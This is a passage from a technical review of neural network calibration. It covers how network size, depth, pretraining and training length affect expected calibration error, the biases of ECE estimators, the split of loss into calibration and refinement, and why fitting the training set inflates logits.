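| 48 | 2.7 million | 73.8% | 10.2% |
| 64 | 4.7 million | 75.3% | 8.2% |

Up to 32 filters, calibration error rose as test error fell, matching the 2017 pattern. Beyond 32 filters, both fell. Alnemari and colleagues compare the rise and fall in calibration error with double descent, but test error had no such peak.

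The second type, MobileNetV2, is designed for phones and other small devices. Its ECE rose at every step, from 1.6% at 214,000 parameters to 7.2% at 19.8 million. The last step widened the network to more than double its parameters, which made it more confident and raised ECE from 5.9% to 7.2%, but raised accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points.

These results also show why parameter counts are a poor guide to calibration across designs. A ScaleCNN with 680,000 parameters and a MobileNetV2 with 9 million both had an accuracy of about 70%, but the MobileNetV2 had an ECE of 5.9%, compared with 9.8% for the ScaleCNN.

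The smallest ScaleCNN had an ECE of 1.3%, which Alnemari and colleagues attribute mainly to the close match between its average confidence (42.5%) and its accuracy (41.7%). But gaps in separate bins do not cancel in ECE, so a value this low means that confidence was also close to accuracy within the bins, at least for most predictions. The network's main weakness is that it was wrong more than half the time. Its confidence was still somewhat informative, averaging 57% on correct answers and 32% on wrong ones.

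Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, tested width on a much larger scale. They used NATS-Bench, a public collection of convolutional networks for research on automated network design. One part of the collection contains 32,768 networks that differ only in their number of filters, which can take eight values from 8 to 64 at each of five places in the network. Another part contains 6,466 networks that differ in their operations and how these connect. Each design was trained separately on three datasets, for a total of 117,702 trained networks.

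Tao and colleagues grouped the 32,768 networks by their total number of filters. On CIFAR-10, calibration got worse over the first few groups and then improved, much as it did for ScaleCNN. On ImageNet16-120, a reduced version of ImageNet with very small images and 120 classes, it got worse as the networks grew. Among networks with the same number of filters at all five places, going from 8 to 64 filters had only a modest effect on CIFAR-10 but raised ECE from 3% to 8% on ImageNet16-120.

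Tao and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have linked size to poor calibration because of survivorship bias. Researchers rarely study small networks that perform badly, so they may overlook that many of these are badly calibrated too. In the part of NATS-Bench where the connections vary, networks with more parameters did not generally have a higher ECE, but their ECE varied less between designs. Survivorship bias could distort a comparison of famous networks, but it cannot explain a trend that appears when one team trains the same design at several widths and reports all the results, as Tao and colleagues did on ImageNet16-120.

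Their data also suggest that accuracy and calibration do not generally conflict. Among the networks with varied connections that exceeded 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones tended to be better calibrated, but this pattern disappeared when all the networks with varied connections were included. The ranking of designs by ECE on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with the ranking on CIFAR-100, even though the two datasets contain similar photographs, and none with the ranking on ImageNet16-120. A design that is well calibrated on one dataset may therefore be badly calibrated on another.

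### Changing only the depth

Fewer experiments have isolated depth. Besides the 2017 series, some evidence comes from early-exit networks, which have classifiers at several depths so that easy images can skip later layers. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) reports that the ECE of one such network on CIFAR-100, MSDNet-Large, rose from 6.2% at the first of its eight exits to 13.9% at the last, with one small dip. A smaller MSDNet was less overconfident, especially at the later exits. In a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, ECE rose from 5.1% at the first of 12 layers to 29.9% at the last.

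The exits of a network share its layers and dataset, so they differ mainly in depth. But an early exit differs somewhat from a separate shallow network, because its layers must also serve the later exits. The result also may not hold for transformers that have learned the task well. This transformer's deeper exits were overconfident, and since confidence cannot exceed 100%, an overconfident classifier with an ECE of 29.9% must get at least 29.9% of the images wrong. The Wide ResNet of 2017 got only 7% of CIFAR-10 images wrong.

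### Families of models

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) asked whether the 2017 pattern held for newer networks. They compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Models in a family share a design and training method but differ in size. The families included convolutional networks as well as vision transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, which process an image as a set of patches. Many of the models had been pretrained on a large collection of images before being fine-tuned on ImageNet.

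Several of the newer families, including ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT (large ResNets), were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. So across image classifiers as a whole, calibration had not worsened as accuracy improved.

To compare sizes within a family, Minderer and colleagues first applied temperature scaling. They used a fifth of the ImageNet validation images to find the best temperature for each model and measured ECE on the rest. This removes any general tendency to be too confident or not confident enough, which can hide other differences between models. It also means that their size trends concern the calibration error that remains after this correction, while the 2017 trends concern the error before it. With that correction, larger members of most families had slightly higher ECEs and consistently lower classification errors. (They also found that the number of bins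 can reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and ECE.)

The one exception Minderer and colleagues report is ResNeXt-WSL, a family of convolutional networks that Facebook researchers pretrained on images with social media hashtags. Its larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. They did not investigate why. The four ResNeXt-WSL models all have 101 layers and differ only in width, and they range from 88 million to 829 million parameters. The SimCLR models, which are 50-layer ResNets pretrained on images without labels, also differ only in width, with one, two or four times the usual number of filters. This family followed the general trend, so width had opposite effects on calibration in two families of convolutional networks.

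Other families are harder to interpret. BiT includes some pairs of models that differ only in depth, such as ResNets with 50 and 101 layers at the usual width, and others that differ only in width, but its smallest and largest models differ in both. The ViT models vary in image patch size as well as network size. A trend across a whole family like this shows the combined effect of scaling it up and can't separate the effect of depth from that of width.

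At any given accuracy, ViT models were also better calibrated than BiT models, and changing a BiT model's size did not give it the same combination of accuracy and calibration. To test whether pretraining data explained this difference between families, Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on three datasets. The table gives their ECEs on ImageNet after temperature scaling.

| Pretraining dataset | Images | 50 layers, usual width | 101 layers, three times the width |
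| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 1.85% | 2.72% |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | 1.82% | 3.11% |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 1.85% | 2.36% |

Using more than 200 times as many images made no difference to the smaller model's calibration and had no consistent effect on the larger model's. The larger model had about 15 times as many parameters and was worse calibrated in every row, but by no more than 1.3 percentage points. That difference is small compared with the 2017 gap between LeNet and the 110-layer ResNet.

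These models also differed in length of pretraining, so the team varied the amount of data and the length of pretraining separately. The amount of data again had little effect. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. For the 101-layer model, it lowered classification error from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. Making a model larger has a similar effect, so comparing a small model with a large one that also trained for longer could easily exaggerate the effect of size.

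### Newer models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 public models on ImageNet. It measured calibration error as a combination of ECE and a class-by-class version of it, which gives much smaller numbers than ECE alone. Across all the models, calibration error had no statistically significant correlation with parameter count or accuracy. It tended to rise with accuracy among convolutional networks and fall with accuracy among transformers, but neither trend was statistically significant.

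Size could still affect calibration despite the lack of correlation across such a mixed collection, because differences in design, data and training could hide the effect. Hesse and colleagues found that some of these factors made a large difference. The average calibration error of 14 convolutional networks trained on ordinary ImageNet was 0.0048, compared with 0.0026 for versions of the same size trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. For 16 transformers, the corresponding errors were 0.0046 and 0.0027. For 19 networks, a newer 300-epoch training recipe lowered the average error from 0.0044 to 0.0026, again with no change in size. A 100-epoch version of the recipe gave 0.0048.

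The benefit of a larger dataset seems to conflict with the BiT results. Part of the reason may be that Hesse and colleagues did not use temperature scaling, so their figures include general overconfidence and underconfidence. They also used existing models, whose makers may have changed the training method along with the dataset, whereas Minderer and colleagues varied only the data in their experiment.

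The two teams also differ on the role of architecture. Minderer and colleagues speculated that ViT and MLP-Mixer were well calibrated partly because they do not use convolutions. Hesse and colleagues matched 46 convolutional networks from 2020 or later with 46 transformers that were almost the same size and trained similarly. The average calibration error was 0.0048 for the convolutional networks and 0.0046 for the transformers, too close to count as a real difference. Newer convolutional networks seem to have caught up with transformers, at least on average.

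Some newer models are underconfident, unlike the overconfident networks of 2017. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. The newer models were more accurate on ImageNet but had higher ECEs because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4%, while a ViT was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8%. These two models have a similar number of parameters, so size cannot explain the difference. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, at 1.6% compared with 2.1% for the ViT.

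Hekler and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the underconfidence comes from the design, the pretraining data or the training method, since all of these changed together. Their tests on medical images suggest that training matters a great deal. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT, a ViT and a ResNet on four datasets, including chest X-rays and breast ultrasound images. On all four, the two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNet, were better calibrated than the two transformers, even though ViT had been better calibrated than ConvNeXt on ImageNet.

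### Data that differ from the training data

Networks in use often receive images unlike their training images. Minderer and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity. Most models became less accurate and less well calibrated as the damage increased, but classification error and calibration error tended to grow more slowly in larger models. At high severity, larger models were better calibrated in most families, a reversal of the size trend. On three other altered versions of ImageNet, including one with drawings and sculptures, more accurate models tended to be better calibrated.

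Underconfidence can create a misleading version of this result. Distribution shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 86% and an average confidence of 77%, and damaged images lower these to 75% and 72%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 3, so the model looks better calibrated, but only because the shift towards overconfidence has offset some of its underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues saw this effect in their newer models. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of test photographs collected in the same way as the original, these models' ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, while the older models' ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher.

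Minderer and colleagues found the same effect in a family of underconfident EfficientNets, but it disappeared on ordinary ImageNet images after temperature scaling. Under distribution shift, temperature scaling made the advantage of larger models clearer, so that advantage is unlikely to be only a side effect of underconfidence.

### Choosing between accuracy and calibration

Minderer and colleagues used selective prediction to study whether to choose a larger model that is more accurate but slightly worse calibrated than a smaller one. In selective prediction, the user accepts only confident predictions and abstains on the rest. Each accepted wrong prediction carries one penalty, and each abstention carries another, whether or not the model would have been right. The team calculated the total penalty for a range of abstention rates and ratios between the two penalties.

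The largest BiT model has about three times as many layers as the smallest and four times the width. Its classification error was 8 percentage points lower, and its ECE was 0.9 points higher. It had the lower total cost at every abstention rate up to 70%, whatever the cost of an abstention. In the ViT family, the larger model's error was 11.8%, compared with 19.4% for the smaller model, and its ECE was 0.7 points higher. The larger ViT model had the lower total cost in every case tested.

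In those pairs, the difference in accuracy was much larger than the difference in calibration. A fairer comparison was between a ViT, whose ECE was 3 points lower, and a ResNeXt-WSL model, whose classification error was 3 points lower. The more accurate ResNeXt-WSL model still had the lower cost in most practical cases. Less accurate models with better calibration had the lower cost only in a few comparisons, at very high abstention rates.

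However, this test is a weaker measure of calibration than it seems. Suppose a mistake carries a penalty of 10 and an abstention a penalty of 1, and the user sets aside the 200 least confident of 1,000 predictions. If the larger model makes 60 mistakes among the remaining 800 predictions and the smaller one makes 110, their total penalties are 800 and 1,300, including 200 for abstentions in each case. Halving the larger model's confidences would ruin its calibration, but the same 200 predictions would still be the least confident, so its total penalty would still be 800. With a fixed abstention rate, the total penalty depends on accuracy and on how well confidence ranks the predictions, which is a matter of refinement.

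The result is therefore a good guide for a clinic whose doctors have time to review a fixed share of images, but a weaker one for a clinic that accepts every prediction above a fixed confidence, because overconfidence then lets extra mistakes through. The second clinic would have to correct the confidences before relying on the larger model's advantage.

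## Can the way calibration is measured create the trend?

Among newer image classifiers, a larger model's ECE is often only about one percentage point higher than a smaller model's. The choice of estimator can create, remove or reverse a difference that small. It can't explain the gap of almost 12 points reported in 2017 between LeNet and the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.

### Cancellation and noise

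Networks rarely give two images exactly the same confidence, so ECE relies on bins, which cause two opposite biases.

Cancellation within bins lowers the estimate. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.82 and are right 75% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.88 and are right 95% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, although both halves are off by 7 points. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data the binned error never exceeds the true one. For any set of bins, they also construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. When they tested a recalibrated network on ImageNet, 15 bins gave an error of about 2%, while finer bins gave at least twice as much. (Finer bins also add noise, which can account for part of such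 an increase.)

Sampling noise raises the estimated calibration error (ECE). If a perfectly calibrated network makes 25 predictions with confidence 0.8, it should get 20 right on average, but it will often get 18 or 22 by chance, a gap of 8 percentage points. ECE adds up the absolute gaps across bins, weighted by bin size, so chance gaps with opposite signs don't cancel. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with realistic confidences a million times in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. With 200 examples and 15 bins, its estimated calibration error was consistently large.

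*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) calculates this bias for a perfectly calibrated model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K bins of equal width and n test examples, the expected squared error is about K/(6n). For 15 bins and 1,000 examples, that is 0.0025, the same as if every bin were off by 5 percentage points. With 100 bins and the same number of examples, the equivalent error is 13 points per bin.

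### Why the noise depends on accuracy

Let A be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and let C be its confidence. Minderer and colleagues show that noise raises the expected squared gap in a bin with n<sub>i</sub> predictions by

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}[A]+\mathrm{Var}[C]-2\,\mathrm{Cov}[A,C]\bigr)=\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)(1-2\delta_i)+\mathrm{Var}[C]\bigr)$$

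Here α<sub>i</sub> is the accuracy in the bin, and δ<sub>i</sub> is the average confidence of the correct predictions there minus that of the wrong ones. In a narrow bin, δ<sub>i</sub> and the variance of C are close to zero, which leaves about α<sub>i</sub>(1 − α<sub>i</sub>)/n<sub>i</sub>. That is 0.24/n<sub>i</sub> at 60% accuracy and 0.09/n<sub>i</sub> at 90%. Above 50% accuracy, noise therefore inflates the estimate more for the less accurate network, which is usually the smaller one.

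This can reverse a comparison between two networks. Suppose a small network is right 60% of the time and its confidence is always close to 0.60, so it is perfectly calibrated. A large network is right 90% of the time and its confidence is always close to 0.91, so its true calibration error is 1%. The table shows the approximate average ECE a researcher would measure with 40,000 test images divided equally among the bins.

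| Bins | Small network | Large network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 6.2% | 3.9% |

Minderer and colleagues found such a reversal in real models when they compared BiT models that differed in size, pretraining data and length of pretraining. After temperature scaling, ECE was almost linear in classification error, but the number of bins determined whether it rose or fell as error increased. Adding bins raises ECE most for the less accurate models, so the more accurate models can look worse calibrated with few bins and better calibrated with many. Temperature scaling makes a reversal more likely because it shrinks the real gaps between confidence and accuracy, and noise adds most to ECE when those gaps are small.

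The team reported that ECE rose slightly with size within most families. Noise probably did not create this rise, and more likely hid part of it, because it would inflate the ECE of the smaller models more.

The 2017 results are even less likely to be an artifact of how calibration was measured. With 15 bins and 10,000 test images, noise adds at most about 2 points to ECE on average. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin, but this only lowers ECE, so it cannot have inflated the ResNet's. It could have lowered LeNet's, but to explain the whole gap between the two networks, large errors in opposite directions would have to alternate within bins less than 7 points wide.

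### Better estimators and their assumptions

No estimator of calibration error works for every possible model. Chatterjee and Barber make this precise for the squared calibration error. If a model's outputs cover some interval around a probability c, then for any estimator there are data on which its average estimate is off by at least about c(1 − c)/2. At c = 0.5 this bound is 0.125, and a larger test set doesn't lower it. Any fix therefore has to make an assumption or measure a quantity that is easier to estimate.

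The simplest fix is to use equal-mass bins, which all hold the same number of predictions. On CIFAR, most confidences are close to 1, so equal-width bins put most predictions in the top bin and leave the others nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins reduced bias for every binned estimator they tried on realistic simulated data. Researchers still have to choose the number of bins, and the method assumes that errors do not cancel much within each bin.

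A debiased estimator subtracts the expected noise from each bin:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\left[\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2-\frac{\text{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)}{|B_m|-1}\right]$$

Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of test examples their corrected estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the usual estimator needs a number proportional to the number of bins. Their proof assumes that the model gives a single confidence within each bin. For other models, overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can still cancel out after the correction. The correction applies to squared calibration error, and they offer only a heuristic version for ordinary ECE.

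The monotone-sweep estimator of Roelofs and colleagues chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two and adds more until accuracy no longer rises steadily from the least to the most confident bin. The method assumes that a network's true accuracy never falls as its confidence rises. In simulations based on ten real image classifiers, its average bias was about 30% lower than the debiased estimator's. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models, so it is better suited to recalibrated networks. Even the sweep estimator needed more than 10,000 examples to detect a calibration error of 2% reliably.

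Other estimators replace bins with a smooth curve. *V-ECE* describes one of these, Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE, which averages over nearby confidences and chooses the window width automatically. It suits networks whose accuracy changes gradually with confidence, because averaging blurs sharper changes. A poorly chosen window can distort the estimate more than bins do. An earlier smoothing method had by far the largest bias in realistic simulations by Roelofs and colleagues.

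Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE, which uses neither bins nor a window. It sorts the predictions by probability, subtracts each probability from its outcome (1 or 0), and averages the products of neighbouring differences. Chance errors in two neighbours are independent, so their product averages zero, while a shared calibration gap of 0.1 contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount the calibration gap moves up and down as probability goes from 0 to 1. The method therefore assumes the gap does not fluctuate wildly.

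*V-ECE* fits a correction on part of the test data to predict whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level, then measures the gap in that direction on the remaining data. Because the direction is fixed in advance, noise in the remaining data averages out, and a wrong direction can only lower the average result. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on average, and it is close to the true error only if the correction usually finds the right direction. In tests on classifiers for tabular data with known calibration errors, most estimators that used the same data for fitting and measuring overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of two-class trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. However, ordinary ECE with equal-mass bins was about as accurate as the standard V-ECE in the two-class case, and estimators of the older type were better at ranking models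 by absolute calibration error, which matters here because comparing network sizes is also a ranking.

A statistical test only checks whether chance alone could explain the errors. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes a test based on the calibrated size ratio, which is the sum of 1/(1 − confidence) over all wrong predictions, divided by the total number of predictions. Its expected value is 1 for a calibrated model. In a set of 1,000 predictions, one mistake at confidence 0.9999 adds 10 to the ratio but at most 0.1 percentage points to ECE. The test assumes independent predictions, no confidence of exactly 1, and enough data for the ratio to follow a normal distribution. With 100 predictions, calibrated models exceeded the test's strictest threshold in 0.7% of simulations instead of the expected 0.13%.

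### Separating calibration from refinement

Log loss needs no bins, and it has an exact split into calibration and refinement. Let f<sub>k</sub> be the probability that a model gives class k, and let C<sub>k</sub> be the true frequency of class k among all inputs that receive the same set of probabilities. The expected log loss is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k C_k\log\frac{C_k}{f_k}\Big]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_k C_k\log C_k\Big]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

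The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others). It splits in the same way, into a calibration error, which is the average of Σ(f<sub>k</sub> − C<sub>k</sub>)², and a refinement error, which is the average of ΣC<sub>k</sub>(1 − C<sub>k</sub>).

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that the calibration error is exactly the loss that the best possible adjustment of the model's probabilities would remove. The remaining loss is the refinement error. Part of it is irreducible, because even the best classifier cannot predict every label. The rest, called grouping loss, arises when a model gives the same probabilities to inputs whose true probabilities differ.

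A larger network can have a lower total loss but a higher calibration error. For example, a small network might choose between two classes with confidence 0.70 and be right 70% of the time, while a large one has confidence 0.97 and is right 90% of the time.

| | Calibration error | Refinement error | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small network | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Large network | 0.053 | 0.325 | 0.378 |

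The large network has the lower log loss despite its ECE of 7%, because it gains much more in refinement than it loses in calibration. If its confidence were 0.999, its log loss would be 0.692, which is worse than the small network's. Recalibration would reduce the large network's log loss to 0.325 with either confidence.

Berta and colleagues show that calibration error and refinement error can change separately in a linear classifier for two classes with normally distributed inputs. Refinement depends only on the direction of the weight vector, which determines how well the classifier separates the classes. Calibration also depends on the vector's length, because longer vectors give more extreme probabilities. Training can improve the direction while making the vector too long. They also found that calibration error reached its minimum before refinement error in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.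 A comparison of two network sizes can therefore depend on when their training stopped.

### The top prediction and the other classes

Guo and colleagues computed ECE only for the class that the network predicts. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three diagnoses, but their true frequencies among such patients are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Its top prediction is perfectly calibrated, yet a doctor who wants to rule out the third diagnosis would underestimate its probability by a factor of three. Class-wise calibration compares probability with frequency separately for each class. Kumar and colleagues let the user give more weight to classes that matter more, such as an aggressive cancer.

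With 1,000 classes, most probabilities are close to zero, so an unweighted average of class-wise calibration errors can be tiny even if the top prediction is 10 percentage points too confident. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) notes that binned class-wise estimators share the limitations of ordinary ECE. Joint calibration of all the class probabilities is a stricter requirement and harder to estimate, because few inputs receive similar probabilities for every class. When Minderer and colleagues repeated their comparison with class-wise versions of ECE, the ranking of individual models changed, but the same model families tended to offer the best combinations of accuracy and calibration.

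### What a comparison of sizes should report

A useless model can still have a good calibration score. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) shows that trivial recalibration methods can appear to match the best ones when researchers leave out measures of predictive quality. A comparison of small and large networks should therefore report accuracy and either log loss or the Brier score alongside ECE.

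A study of network size should report ECE under several estimators and bin counts, along with the number of test examples. If the networks' ranking by ECE changes with the estimator, the data do not support a claim about size. Researchers can check for noise by keeping each network's confidences and randomly labeling each prediction "correct" or "wrong" with those probabilities. The average ECE over many such draws is the value expected from a perfectly calibrated network with the same confidences.

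Finally, the comparison should include every measure before and after recalibration, with the correction fitted and tested on separate data. The results before recalibration apply to someone who uses the network's probabilities as they are. If a larger network has a higher ECE before recalibration but a lower log loss afterwards, its extra calibration error came mostly from the scale of its logits, and it is the better choice for a user with some labelled data for recalibration.

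## Why does fitting the training set completely make a network overconfident?

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower its training log loss by enlarging its logits. This changes none of its answers, but it raises its confidence on every input, including the new ones it gets wrong. Unless regularisation or early stopping limits the logits, training therefore keeps raising confidence after there are no mistakes left to correct. (Overconfidence can also arise in models that are not overparametrised.)

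### Scaling up the logits

Suppose we multiply all of a network's logits by a positive number c, which leaves every prediction unchanged. If z<sub>y</sub> is the original logit of the true class, the log loss on one example becomes

$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{-c\,(z_y-z_j)}\Bigr)$$

For a correctly classified example, every difference z<sub>y</sub> − z<sub>j</sub> is positive, so the loss falls towards zero as c grows. For a misclassified example, at least one difference is negative, and the loss eventually grows in proportion to c. The training loss is therefore lowest at some finite c if the network gets even one training example wrong, but keeps falling as c grows if it gets them all right.

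A two-class case shows how this affects predictions on new data. The margin of an example is the logit of its true class minus the largest logit of any other class, so it is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. Suppose a network's margins are all +2 or −2, which gives it a confidence of 0.88 on every input. It correctly classifies all the training examples and 90% of the test examples. The table shows what happens as its logits grow.

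| Size of margins | Confidence | Training log loss | Test log loss | Test ECE | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10% |

Multiplying the logits by 5 increases the margins from 2 to 10 and cuts the training loss by a factor of almost 3,000. On the test set, the loss on each correct prediction also falls from 0.127 to 0.00005, but the loss on each wrong one rises from 2.13 to 10.00, so the average test loss triples. Test log loss keeps rising as the logits grow, while ECE levels off at 0.10.

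The ideal confidence for this test set is 0.90, which corresponds to margins of about 2.2. Dividing the enlarged logits by about 4.55 would restore those margins. Training increases the margins past this point because the training loss depends only on the training set, where accuracy is 100%.

If the network also made mistakes on the training set, again with margins all of one size, training loss would be lowest when confidence equalled training accuracy. The margins would then have size 2.2 with a training error of 10%, 4.6 with 1% and 6.9 with 0.1%. With no training error, the loss would keep falling as the margins grew, so no finite size would minimise it. In this simple model, ECE on the test set at the lowest training loss equals training accuracy minus test accuracy, which is the generalisation gap.

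### Why the weights keep growing

Gradient descent does find these ever larger logits, at least in simple models. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves this for linear classifiers on separable data, which is data that some linear classifier can sort without a mistake. Adding a small multiple of such a classifier's weights to any other weights raises the margin of every training example and lowers the loss, so the gradient is never exactly zero. But with a small enough step size, gradient descent must bring the gradient ever closer to zero, which is possible only if every margin grows without limit.

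They also found how the weights grow. After t steps,

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t, if at all. The direction of the weights settles on the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples, while their length keeps increasing. The increase is slow because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margins grow. If it takes 150 steps to reach a certain margin, it takes roughly 150², or 22,500, to double it.

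This theorem covers linear classifiers, so it applies to a deep network's last layer only if the earlier layers have stopped changing. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) extends it to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the logits by the L-th power of that factor. In the simplest such networks, L is the number of layers. The norm of the weights grows roughly as (log t)<sup>1/L</sup>, so the logits still grow roughly as log t at any depth. Residual connections, the shortcuts in a ResNet, usually break this scaling property, but *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) covers many networks that lack it.

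In this account, size matters because a larger network can fit the whole training set, or fit it sooner, and so spends more of its training with no mistakes to limit the growth of its logits. The results above do not imply that depth or width makes logits grow faster.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, looked for this effect in the gradients of networks learning modular arithmetic. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the gradients pointed largely in a direction that scaled up the logits without changing any answers. When the researchers removed that part of each update, the networks learned to solve new problems much sooner. This is direct evidence that training can mostly scale up the logits, although the tasks were artificial and the networks tiny.

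### Test error and test log loss can move in opposite directions

In the two-class example, test error stays fixed while test log loss rises. In real networks, error can even fall as log loss rises, because the direction of the weights is still improving. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation for 4,000 epochs, with these results on the training images and on a separate validation set:

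| Epoch | Norm of last layer's weights | Training error | Training log loss | Validation error | Validation log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

Their theory predicts this for linear classifiers. If the classifier that training approaches gets even one validation example wrong, validation log loss must grow at least as fast as log t. They conclude that a rising validation loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and recommend using validation error to decide when to stop. This is good advice for someone who needs only the predicted class, but following it produces worse probabilities.

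Guo and colleagues saw the same divergence in their 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250, they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value, and both test error and test log loss dropped immediately. Over the rest of training, the network overfitted to log loss while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that very large networks still overfit, but in their probabilities rather than their choice of class.

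*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reports an experiment in which average test log loss began to climb after a similar cut in the learning rate at epoch 150. The loss on correctly classified test examples kept falling, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones, as in the two-class example.

### How much regularisation is enough?

Weight decay can stop the growth because it makes large weights costly. Suppose that, in the two-class example, a single weight w sets the size of all the margins, and training minimises log(1 + e<sup>−w</sup>) + (λ/2)w². The minimum lies where

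$$\frac{1}{1+e^{w}} = \lambda w$$

The left side is the amount by which confidence falls short of 1. With 90% test accuracy, three penalty strengths give these results:

| Penalty λ | Size of margins | Confidence | Test ECE | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2.13 | 0.894 | 0.006 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.966 | 0.066 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 7.23 | 0.9993 | 0.099 | 10% |

Test error is the same in every row, so a developer who chose λ by accuracy would have no reason to prefer the well-calibrated network. This may be why Guo and colleagues found that ECE kept improving as they increased weight decay past the point of best accuracy. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* also suggests that weight decay helps calibration by limiting the size of the weights.

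The optimiser can make weight decay much weaker than it seems. Adam divides the gradient for each weight by its recent size plus a small constant ε, so its steps stay large even when the gradients are tiny. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, trained small transformers on arithmetic with this type of optimiser. They first corrected the softmax calculation, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the loss to zero at a margin of about 16.6. The margins then kept growing unless the researchers used weight decay, which made them level off near log(1/ε), or 18.4 for the default ε of 10<sup>−8</sup>. At that margin, all the wrong classes together receive a probability of about one in 100 million.

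Barron and colleagues explain that once gradients are much smaller than ε, weight decay of strength λ acts like an ordinary penalty of strength ελ. If a network still made mistakes on new data, such a weak penalty would leave it badly overconfident. Their transformers learned the arithmetic almost perfectly, so near-certainty was appropriate.

Early stopping also limits the logits, because weights take time to grow. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied logistic regression with noisy labels and at least as many features as training examples. They proved that if gradient descent runs forever, test log loss grows without limit and the predicted probabilities never converge to the true ones. If it stops at the ideal time, the probabilities approach the true ones as the training set grows. Finding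 that time requires knowing the true weights, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable stopping rule.

Wu and colleagues also show that stopping after t steps of size η gives weights whose norm is between 0.585 and 3.415 times what it would be with a penalty of λ = 1/(ηt). Training ten times longer is therefore roughly like using a tenth of the penalty.

### The calibration generalisation gap

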